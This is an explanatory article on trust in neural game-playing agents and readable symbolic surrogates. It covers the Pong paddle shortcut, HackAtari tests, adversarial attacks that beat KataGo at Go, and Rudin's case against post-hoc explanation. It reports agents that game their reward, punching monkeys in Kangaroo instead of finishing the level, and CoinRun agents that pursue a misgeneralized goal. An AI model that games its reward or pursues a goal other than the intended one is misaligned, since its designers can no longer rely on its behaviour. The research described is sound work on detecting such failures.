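# Trust in neural game-playing agents and the use of logic-based surrogates

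## Neural game agents and rule-based policies: the basics

A neural game-playing agent is a program that plays a game by feeding a description of the current situation into an artificial neural network and making the move the network outputs. The agent learns which moves to make through deep reinforcement learning, rather than following rules written by a programmer. It plays the game many thousands of times while a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that moves which led to a higher score become more likely. Such agents play many video games well, some of them better than people. But training produces a long list of weights, and someone who has the complete list can still be unable to work out why the agent jumps at one moment and runs at the next. This property, called opacity, limits how far anyone can justifiably rely on the agent,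 especially once something in the game changes.

One proposed remedy is to copy the network's behaviour into a readable symbolic model, such as a decision tree, a set of logic rules or a short program, or to have such a model play in the network's place. Judging whether this helps requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a little logic.

### States, actions and returns

Getout is a small platform game in which the agent must fetch a key and carry it to a door while an enemy moves around. At every time step the game is in a state, which in Getout consists of the positions of the agent, key, door and enemy. The agent takes an action, such as left, right or jump, and the game moves to a new state and gives a reward, a number that can be zero or negative. The return is the total reward over an episode (one play from start to finish), and in most games it is the score. Training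 algorithms usually discount the return, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1 (0.99 is common), so that earlier rewards count for more than later ones.

A policy is the function that gives the agent's action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A neural policy is computed by a neural network, while a symbolic policy consists of logic rules, a decision tree or a short program. In the game Getout, a useful rule can be as short as "jump if an enemy is close".

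The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from s onward. Suppose the enemy is two steps away, with Q(s, jump) = 12 and Q(s, right) = 2. If the policy jumps here with probability 0.8 and walks right with probability 0.2, then V(s) = 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is +2 for jumping and −8 for walking right.

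### The games

Most experiments use old console games. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that runs Atari 2600 games on modern computers, and *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning. Three of its games recur in the work on readable policies. In Pong, the player moves the right-hand paddle and tries to get the ball past a computer-controlled paddle on the left. Agents have picked up misleading cues even in this simple game. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders towards her captive child, collecting fruit and punching monkeys on the way.

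Atari games mostly test reflexes, so *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, 2023) introduced three small games that require reasoning about relations between objects: Getout, Loot and Threefish (also written 3Fishes). In Loot, the agent collects keys and opens the matching chests. In Threefish, the agent is a fish that has to eat a smaller fish and avoid a bigger one. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) gives two reference points for scores in these games. Random play averages −22.5 in Getout, 0.6 in Loot and −0.7 in Threefish, while human players average 13.5, 5.7 and 2.5.

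### How DQN and PPO train a neural policy

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learns to estimate the value of each action. Its input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is an estimate of Q(s,a) for each available action. During training the agent makes some moves at random, to explore, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. All its moves are random at first, falling to one in ten after the first million frames. The algorithm stores each step's state, action, reward r and next state s′ in a memory. It then draws a batch of stored steps at random and compares each estimate with the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the estimate was 8, the reward 0 and the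 best next value 10, the target with γ = 0.99 is 9.9, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that the estimate rises a little. The steps are drawn at random because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and learning from them in order tends to be unstable. With the same network design and training settings for every game, DQN beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls learning a policy directly from pixels a major achievement, and dates success on 57 Atari games to 2020.

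Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the current policy plays for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the game at once. The algorithm then uses a learned estimate of V(s) to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected from that state. It raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Reusing each batch of play for several rounds of updates makes fuller use of the data but can push the policy much too far. PPO therefore clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, typically to the range 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy jumped with probability 0.5 in some state and jumping turned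 out well, the training objective improves until the probability reaches 0.6, and raising it further on the basis of that batch brings no more improvement. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Researchers often call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic.

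DQN and PPO agents give a surrogate different information to imitate. A DQN agent's policy is implicit: it takes the action with the highest estimated value. The gap between that value and the next highest measures how much the network's estimates favour the chosen action. A PPO agent outputs action probabilities and a separate estimate of V(s). Neither agent's outputs explain why it chose an action. Its weights don't offer a readable explanation either. The layer sizes in the 2013 DQN paper imply roughly 680,000 weights, and no single weight represents "enemy" or "close".

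### Pixels and object lists

An object-centric state lists the objects in a game with their positions and other attributes. For Pong, it could describe the ball and both paddles with far fewer numbers than the 28,224 grey values in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Rules about enemies and keys need this kind of state because those objects must be identified from the pixels before a rule can refer to them.

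Most symbolic work on Atari games takes its list of objects from OCAtari, a software library by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023). The library gives each object's category, position (x and y), width, height and colour, and it can leave out displays such as the score. It can find objects in two ways. The first filters the image by colour and by where on the screen an object can be, which is feasible because Atari programmers used few colours. The second reads the console's 128 bytes of working memory. To find out which byte holds what, the developers tracked objects with the image method while people and agents played, looked for correlations between the tracked positions and the bytes, and changed single bytes to see what moved on the screen. Some games need more decoding, such as Kangaroo, where the player's position is spread over several bytes and height is stored as a category code.

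Reading memory is about 50 times faster than filtering the image, and it is accurate. On seven games, its detections reached an average F1 score of 94 per cent, measured against the library's own image method. F1 penalises both missed and invented objects. Two neural networks that had learned to find objects from pixels alone reached 77 and 31 per cent. Reading memory therefore lets researchers study decisions without first solving object detection, which was still hard for learned vision on these games, but it also means that they no longer test perception. Mnih and colleagues deliberately withheld the emulator's internal state from their network, whereas a symbolic agent on OCAtari gets its input from that state. This input can include objects that are not visible at that moment, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man that has blinked off for a few frames. It also leaves out some visible things,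 such as the mazes in the Pac-Man games, which are not stored in memory as objects.

Sha and colleagues also skip object detection in three non-Atari games, Getout, Loot and Threefish, and take the object list straight from the game. Most recently, Delfosse and colleagues made extraction unnecessary for Atari too. For JAXtari, they reprogrammed more than 45 of the games from scratch so that the object list is part of the game's own state. Their version passes on only objects that appear on the screen and withholds internal counters. A PPO agent gets through 100 million steps on one graphics processor in under seventeen minutes with object lists, and in under an hour with pixels.

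A policy does not become readable just because its input is a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on OCAtari's object lists, using the x and y positions of the moving objects in the last two frames. These agents did at least as well as pixel-based PPO agents on eight games. Pong has three moving objects, so its agent receives twelve numbers as input. The network that processes them is much smaller than DQN, but it still has two hidden layers of 64 units each and several thousand weights, and nobody can read it either.

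### Rules, trees and programs

Logic rules state a policy in terms of objects and relations. The system of Delfosse and colleagues, which they named NUDGE, learned this one for Getout:

```
jump(agent) :- type(O1, agent), type(O2, enemy), closeby(O1, O2).
```

The sign ":-" stands for "if" and the commas for "and", so the whole line means that the agent jumps if some object O1 is the agent, some object O2 is an enemy, and the two are close. `type` and `closeby` are predicates, which are named properties or relations that may or may not hold for given objects. A predicate together with the things it applies to, such as `closeby(O1, O2)`, is an atom. The head of the rule, before ":-", contains the action, and the body, after it, contains the conditions. O1 and O2 are variables, which can stand for any object in the game. Logic with variables that range over objects is called first-order logic.

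To apply the rule, a program substitutes objects for the variables. If obj1 is the agent and obj2 is an enemy, then O1 = obj1, O2 = obj2 satisfies both `type` conditions, and the rule applies if `closeby(obj1, obj2)` is also true. The reverse assignment fails because obj2 is not the agent. A separate computation, called the grounding of the predicate, determines from the two objects' positions whether they count as close. The result is true or false in a textbook logic program, but in NUDGE it is a degree between 0 and 1, and the rules also have weights.

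A decision tree reaches its action through a series of questions. Each inner node of the tree tests something about the state, each answer leads down a branch to the next test, and each end point, or leaf, names an action. The example takes one node and two leaves:

```
distance between agent and enemy < 10 ?
    yes: jump
    no:  right
```

In an ordinary tree, every test compares one feature of the state with one threshold. Such tests are easy to read, and they work here because someone has supplied the distance as a feature. If the tree has only the raw coordinates, closeness is harder to express. On a chart with the agent's x-position on one axis and the enemy's on the other, the states in which the two are close form a diagonal band, but tests such as "agent_x < 40" can cut the chart only along vertical and horizontal lines. The tree has to approximate the band with a staircase of many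 small boxes, so a reader sees many coordinate tests instead of the idea "close".

An oblique test compares a combination of features, usually a weighted sum, with a threshold. Two such tests, enemy_x − agent_x < 10 and agent_x − enemy_x < 10, describe exactly when the horizontal distance between the enemy and the agent is less than 10. In Pong, "the ball is above my paddle" takes only one test, which compares ball_y with paddle_y. Oblique trees can therefore be much smaller than ordinary ones, but a single test may mix many features. The difference between two positions is easy to understand, but few people could say what it means for 0.3 × ball_y − 1.2 × paddle_y + 0.7 × ball_speed to be below 4.

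The third form is a program in an ordinary language such as Python:

```python
def policy(agent, enemies):
    if any(abs(e.x - agent.x) < 10 for e in enemies):
        return "jump"
    return "right"
```

All three versions produce the same jump when there is one enemy, but they are not interchangeable. A tree has a fixed set of input features, so the existing five-enemy version of Getout would require new features and probably new branches. The rule would still work unchanged because O2 can stand for any enemy, and the program would still work because it loops over a list. However, a tree always ends in exactly one leaf, so it always yields a decision. A set of rules may select two actions at once, or none, so it needs another mechanism to decide what to do in those cases. Programs can do arithmetic, store information from earlier frames and call other functions, which makes them the most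 flexible of the three but also the easiest to make unreadable.

Saulières reviews works found in a search that ran up to 2024. Of these, 17 copy a trained agent into a decision tree, five into a program and only two into rules. Among the works whose policies are readable from the start, 12 use rules and 10 use trees.

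## What opacity hides and why it limits trust

A policy can be public and still be opaque. Anyone can download the weights of KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, but the weights do not show why it chose any particular move.

Trusting an agent means relying on it, for example by copying its moves or leaving part of a game to it. The trust is warranted if there is evidence about how the agent will behave when someone relies on it. Confidence alone does not warrant trust, because people can feel confident about an agent that is about to fail. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate policies for trust. They meant something close to warranted trust, namely whether a person can check that the agent picks the correct action for the correct reasons.

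Trust in a game-playing program matters when people learn from it or play alongside it, though little depends on it when the program just plays Pong. Go players study with KataGo, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who will own each point on the board to measure the tension in a position. If those estimates are wrong for some kind of position, the errors carry over into what students learn and what researchers measure. People who play as an agent's teammates have to anticipate what it will do.

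Researchers value games mainly as a convenient way to test claims about AI systems in general. They can run a game thousands of times, change one rule and measure the effect exactly, and nobody gets hurt when the agent fails. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it ought to be an easy case. The programs are far stronger than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and the game is already adversarial. If dependable behaviour is hard to achieve in Go, they argue, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications.

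### The argument from opacity to distrust

The case against relying on opaque agents has three premises:

1. A neural network's weights do not show the reasons for its actions.
2. A high score does not show that the reasons are good ones.
3. Trusting an agent in a changed game requires either knowledge of its reasons or very wide testing.

Here, an agent's reason means a feature of the game that its choice depends on, together with how the choice depends on it. If the height of the enemy's paddle determines where a Pong agent moves, that height is the agent's reason, even if its designers intended something else. The worry is that the agent has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training game but doesn't make that action right.

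Someone who has only the weights and the score therefore has little basis for trusting the agent once the game changes. An opaque agent may still play well, and people may still be able to rely on it in the game it trained on, where a record of thousands of episodes is good evidence of how it will perform.

### How far a network's reasons can be recovered

A network's weights determine every action, so they must contain the information behind it, and the claim that weights do not show reasons is too strong if taken literally. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Çağlar Aytekin, who showed that networks built from ReLU units are equivalent to decision trees. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so it is always either on or off. For a given pattern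 of units that are on, the network computes a weighted sum, and the tests in the equivalent tree determine which pattern applies.

This does not make the network readable. Even a small Pong network with two layers of 64 units has 2^128 conceivable on-off patterns, or about 3 × 10^38. Only some can occur, but a tree covering those is still far too big for anyone to read.

The obstacle is the difficulty of extracting an agent's reasons, which complexity theory offers a way to measure. Suppose a decision tree chooses "up" in some state, and we want to know the smallest number of features that would have to change for it to choose something else. A computer can check every leaf with a different action, count the features that fail the tests on the way to that leaf, and take the smallest count. The time this takes grows modestly with the size of the tree. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved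 that the same question is NP-complete for networks with several layers. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can answer it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size. Kohler and colleagues cite this work as an objective reason to prefer trees.

The result has limits. Some questions are hard for trees too, such as finding the smallest set of features that guarantees the chosen action. The proof also concerns the worst case, so questions about a particular network may be easier to answer. And it compares models by how computing time grows with their size, so it doesn't show that a person could understand a tree with a million leaves.

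Another approach is to study the network's activations, the numbers its units output while it processes a position. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to use these numbers to predict a fact about the game, such as which piece stands on a given chess square. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that fact, even though nobody could have found it by looking at the weights.

But a network can contain information that it does not use. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses an attack to test whether models that generate chess moves rely on the board state that a probe reads from them. The attacker always picks the legal move after which the probe's reading of the board is most wrong. If the internal board has a causal effect on the model's next move, an idea that goes back to work by Nanda and colleagues in 2023 and by Karvonen in 2024,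 corrupting it should lead the model to make illegal moves. Probes therefore weaken the first premise without overturning it. They can recover parts of what a network represents, for concepts that someone thought to look for, but they don't fully explain why it made one move and not another.

### The Pong shortcut

The best evidence that a high score can hide bad reasons comes from Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found it with agents they call SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which all information has to take the form of quantities that people have names for. SCoBots have two of them, followed by a stage that selects the action:

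1. An object extractor turns the screen into an object list. The experiments used OCAtari's lists, with each object's previous position included.
2. A fixed set of functions, chosen by people, computes relations between the objects, such as the distance between two of them along one axis, or an object's speed.
3. An action selector picks the move from these numbers. It starts out as a small neural network trained with PPO. The researchers then distil it, which means that they train a decision tree on the actions the network chooses, and the tree plays in the network's place.

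On nine Atari games, SCoBots did about as well as PPO agents that learned from pixels, with both trained for 20 million frames. In Pong, where the maximum score is 21, SCoBots averaged 17.2 points and the pixel agents averaged 16.4.

The researchers then traced the path through the Pong tree for individual game states. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely left out the ball, although it would be sensible to compare the height of one's own paddle with that of the ball. The researchers noticed that the game's program makes the enemy paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay. To measure how closely, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6 per cent, though Kohler and colleagues give it as 99.9 per cent. With a correlation of 99.6 per cent, a straight-line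 prediction of the ball's height from the paddle's leaves less than 1 per cent of the variation unexplained. An agent that follows the enemy paddle therefore gets almost the same reward in training as one that follows the ball. The paddle may even be the better cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

This finding concerned one tree and left open whether ordinary neural agents rely on the same cue. To find out, the researchers modified the game to create NoEnemy, a version in which the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. Agents trained on normal Pong dropped to the level of random play, including the pixel-based PPO and DQN agents as well as the SCoBots.

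A missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could cause a failure by itself. A second version, LazyEnemy, reduces this problem. Everything stays visible and the ball behaves normally, but the enemy stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer shows where the ball is. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues later tested a larger set of agents on LazyEnemy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). PPO fell from 18 points to −15 and DQN from 19 to −15, where the lowest possible score is −21. A PPO agent that received simplified images, with the objects as plain masks, fell only from 19 to 12, so the shortcut is not inevitable.

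Importance maps, the standard tool for explaining such agents, had not revealed the problem. These maps mark the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. The maps for the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents appeared to attend to everything relevant. An importance map shows where the relevant inputs are but not how the network uses them. An agent that aims at the ball while watching its opponent could produce the same map as one that infers the ball's position from its opponent.

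Once the researchers knew about the shortcut, they could easily remove it. They deleted the enemy from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new SCoBots scored 17.5 in normal Pong, no worse than before, and could also play NoEnemy. They won by returning steep shots that the enemy has trouble reaching, which does not require knowing where the enemy is. In another experiment, agents given extra reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball also did not depend on the enemy. Kohler and colleagues later fixed a Pong program without retraining by replacing the enemy's height with the ball's.

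### Lower scores in easier games

Blüml and colleagues investigated whether Pong is an exception. Earlier studies had tested trained agents on harder versions of their games, but lower scores on those versions prove little, because people do worse on harder games too. The team therefore built HackAtari, a collection of more than 220 variations of Atari games, most of which are meant to be easier than the original or equally hard. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites the console's memory during play. For LazyEnemy, it uses the ball's horizontal speed to detect when the ball is heading for the agent, and whenever it is, writes the enemy's previous height back into memory.

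The main experiment covered 17 games and 32 variations. The agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and got no further training before the test. Some of the results, with the scores of human players for comparison:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: enemy stops after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
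| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player's figure is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play from the agent's score in both the original game and the variation, then divide the change in this margin by the original margin. Random play in Pong scores −20.6. PPO scores 38.6 points above that in the original game and 5.6 points above it in the variation, so its performance change is (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, or −85 per cent.

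Every type of agent did worse across the full set of variations. IMPALA, an algorithm that trains on many copies of a game at once and here had a larger network, was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, and its average stayed above the level of human experts. Even so, its performance fell by more than 50 per cent on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. SCoBots had the smallest loss, about 20 per cent overall, and lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. As expected, colour changes barely affected agents that work with lists of objects, but most gameplay changes still greatly reduced their performance. The tests did not include agents that learn a model of the game and plan with it.

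The researchers ran the human study to check that the variations were not harder than the original games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more with their score recorded, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems. One passage in the paper gives 134, but the account of the exclusions supports 128. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where it alters the maze.

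The comparison between people and machines is less fair than the paper's title suggests. The human participants all played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, while the agents could not learn between the two tests. The participants could also read instructions, and the information page for Freeway told them that all cars would be stopped. They were beginners who started from low scores, so they had plenty of room to improve. The study does establish that most of the changes leave the game no harder, which is enough for the argument here. PPO guides its chicken across a busy road 31 times but across a road full of parked cars only 8 times, and difficulty cannot explain that drop.

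A lower score is not always evidence of a shortcut, however. The Boxing agents had only seen their own figure in one colour, and a PPO agent given object masks instead of raw images scored 96 both before and after the colour changed. The agents using raw images failed because of how their networks recognise the figure, so their lower scores are little evidence of why they punch.

### When the agent has learned another goal

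In Kangaroo, both agents in the table scored zero once the monkeys and coconuts were gone, although nothing stood between them and the captive child. Punching monkeys earns more in total than climbing up to the child, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch, which probably explains the scores. Delfosse and colleagues found that pixel-based agents and unguided SCoBots reached fairly high scores without completing the level. After they added a reward for moving towards the child, SCoBots completed the level every time. The original agents had maximised a reward that did not match the aim described in the game's manual.

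An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described the best-known example in 2022. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when the experimenters moved the coin, the trained agents still headed for the end of the level.

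This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the changed game but uses them to pursue a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. The Pong agents, by contrast, lost their skill and could no longer hit the ball. An agent with the wrong goal can be harder to spot because it still runs and jumps as competently as before.

CoinRun also shows that varied training does not prevent such failures by itself. The agents had practised on many automatically generated levels, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level never varied, and the agents failed when it changed.

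### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Go is the best place to check whether such problems disappear once an agent is strong enough, because its programs have long been far better than any human. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it completely. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search per move is measured in visits, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

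Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can easily beat the adversary. Its main method is the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend in time and loses the whole ring. People can learn to carry out the attack themselves and can explain to a novice how to stop it. Nothing in KataGo's earlier record against strong players had suggested that it could misjudge such a simple shape.

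KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then examined whether this and two other defences hold up against new adversaries:

- **Practice on known attack positions.** A new cyclic adversary won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, it still won 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 per cent at 512 visits. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Yet another cyclic adversary then won 56 per cent against the May 2024 network, at 65,536 visits.
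- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries. The ninth, trained against this final version, won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. An adversary that had taken no part in the rounds won 81 per cent at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the computing power that went into the defence, though it managed only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.
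- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, might judge groups by a local rule that breaks down for large rings. The researchers trained a Go program of professional strength on a vision transformer instead, a design without this restriction. It lost 78 per cent of its games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits.

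The defences made attacks harder to carry out, and any one known attack was easy to block, but they offered limited protection against new attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program only meets an opponent that shares its blind spots. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not establish how vulnerable later KataGo networks are.

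### Testing without reading

The third premise allows two routes to trust in a changed game: knowing the agent's reasons or testing it very widely. The evidence from Atari and Go supports testing more than advocates of readable policies tend to admit. Nobody had to read a network to discover that PPO cannot cross a road of parked cars. The Go adversaries, too, found their attacks by playing against KataGo and observing its responses. Automated search can reduce the effort of testing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations where a trained agent fails. It works with any type of agent and, unlike the Go attacks, does not require training an opponent first.

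Ruling out rare failures by testing takes many episodes. If an agent gets through 30 independent episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, since an agent that fails 9.5 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of producing 30 clean episodes in a row (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and even then it applies only to episodes of the kind tested. CoinRun agents could have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place and still failed when it was moved. An average over ordinary games is almost no guide to how an agent will perform against an opponent who picks the situation, as KataGo's record shows.

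Testers also have to think of the right change to make to the game, and knowing the agent's reasons helps most with this. Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy invisible because the tree suggested that the agent relied on the enemy's paddle, and the altered game confirmed it. Without that hint, a tester might have tried faster balls or different colours and found nothing wrong with the agent's aim.

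Reading a policy is not always enough to understand its behavior. The tree showed a comparison between two paddles, but a reader also had to know how the enemy moves to see why the agent won anyway and when it would stop winning. A readable policy is also not necessarily robust. The SCoBots in the HackAtari tests were decision trees, and they still lost points on many of the altered games. Their readability gives people a chance to predict such a failure, or repair its cause, before anyone relies on the agent.

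A tree is also direct evidence only about itself. The Pong tree revealed how one SCoBot chose its moves, but a separate experiment established that the pixel-based networks failed in the same way.

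## Explaining a network versus replacing it

Reading the Pong tree was worthwhile because the tree chose the moves. Researchers also call an agent "interpretable" when a network plays and a tree describes it, or when rules and a network share control. In those cases, someone who reads the tree or rules learns much less about the agent.

### Which model makes the moves

When a surrogate is used to explain a network, the network still chooses the actions. *ORCAID* (2026), for example, fits a small set of rules to a trained network so that the rules' actions stay close to the network's. People can use the rules to predict what the network will do, but nothing constrains the network to follow them. A good match in the states tested is also weak evidence of a match in untested states.

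A distilled replacement plays the game instead of the network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used a network and its action values to train decision trees, which then played in its place. A reader can work out from such a tree exactly what the agent will do in any state. Differences between the tree and the network no longer make the tree misleading, because the tree now chooses the moves.

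A symbolic policy can also learn directly from reward, without a teacher. Saulières describes an example by Silva and colleagues for CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They trained a tree that can output action probabilities, then converted it into an ordinary tree with yes-or-no tests. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, points out how easily a reader can see that the resulting policy treats left and right differently. Here too, a reader can tell exactly what the agent does, provided the converted tree is the version that plays.

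In a hybrid, rules and a network share control. *BlendRL* (2024) weights the two at every step, so the rules explain a move only to the extent that they were weighted at that step. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) uses rules to steer exploration and rescale the network's action values, so a reader cannot derive the final choice from the rules alone. Another kind of hybrid uses a program as a shield that overrides the network's unsafe actions. *MoËT* (2019) contrasts this with a program that replaces the network. A reader of the shield can tell which actions it will block, but not why the network proposed them.

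The labels used in the literature don't distinguish models that explain a network from models that replace it. Saulières counts 34 works with surrogate models and 54 with policies that are readable from the start, but the 34 include decision trees built to play, such as those of Bastani and colleagues.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against fitting a second model to explain an unreadable one. Her examples came mostly from criminal justice and medicine, but her central argument applies to any surrogate meant to stand in for a whole network. Nobody would need the network if the surrogate always matched it. A surrogate that matches less often, say on 90 per cent of decisions, will sometimes mislead users, and they may not know when.

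Even near-perfect agreement would not show that the two models use the same features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A model that uses race could therefore imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history.

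The same problem arises in Pong, where the heights of the ball and the enemy paddle are so closely correlated that a surrogate that tracks the ball could match a network that tracks the paddle in almost every ordinary frame. This high agreement would hide the network's shortcut of relying on the enemy paddle.

Rudin adds that an explanation leaves developers with two models to debug instead of one. She also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. If a readable model does equally well, there is no need to explain an unreadable one. COMPAS, for example, uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

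### Replies to Rudin

The network may play better than a readable replacement. Fleisher notes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for neural networks in game AI. In a 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues conceded that no general method produced readable policies that performed well in deep reinforcement learning. They also noted that an early system for writing policies as programs did slightly worse than the networks it started from.

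The survey discusses how to tell in advance whether an equally good readable policy exists. For ordinary prediction tasks, it gives a partial answer based on the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. If this set is large enough to contain a complicated model and everything close to it, and simple models can approximate every complicated model of that kind, then the set also contains at least one simple model. A rough test of the set's size is to train several very different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, that suggests the set is large. The survey lists finding such a test for reinforcement learning as an open problem.

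Fleisher's main reply is that a surrogate can provide real understanding even though it works differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Scientists learn from models that are false in known ways. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that molecules take up negligible space and do not attract each other, yet it gives roughly correct pressures under many conditions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity, but distinguishes useful idealisations from deceptive explanations.

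The comparison is weaker for game-playing agents than for gases. Physicists know under which conditions the gas law fails, whereas the user of a surrogate often knows only its average match rate. But an imperfect surrogate can still help people find faults. Fleisher's example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single input, showed that the classifier was using snow in the background. Developers can test such a suspicion on the original network by changing the snow.

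Results from complexity theory favour Rudin's position. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports proofs that it is computationally intractable to produce explanations that are both readable and exact for most non-trivial models. However, *No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that such models also need explaining. For example, a long path through a decision tree can include tests that don't affect the action, and a reader may mistake them for reasons.

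### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is meant to cover all of an agent's behaviour. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, built one for each of 13 Atari games. The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Their program grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites and recorded each sprite's position, speed and appearance. They then let each agent play 25 episodes, varying the number of idle moves at the start, and trained a decision tree to predict its actions.

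On five further episodes, the trees predicted from 58 per cent (Boxing) to 99.9 per cent (Kung Fu Master) of the actions. This was a mild test, because these episodes differed from the training episodes only by a few more idle moves at the start. In another version, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, which made play more varied, and accuracy in Seaquest fell from 99 to 73 per cent.

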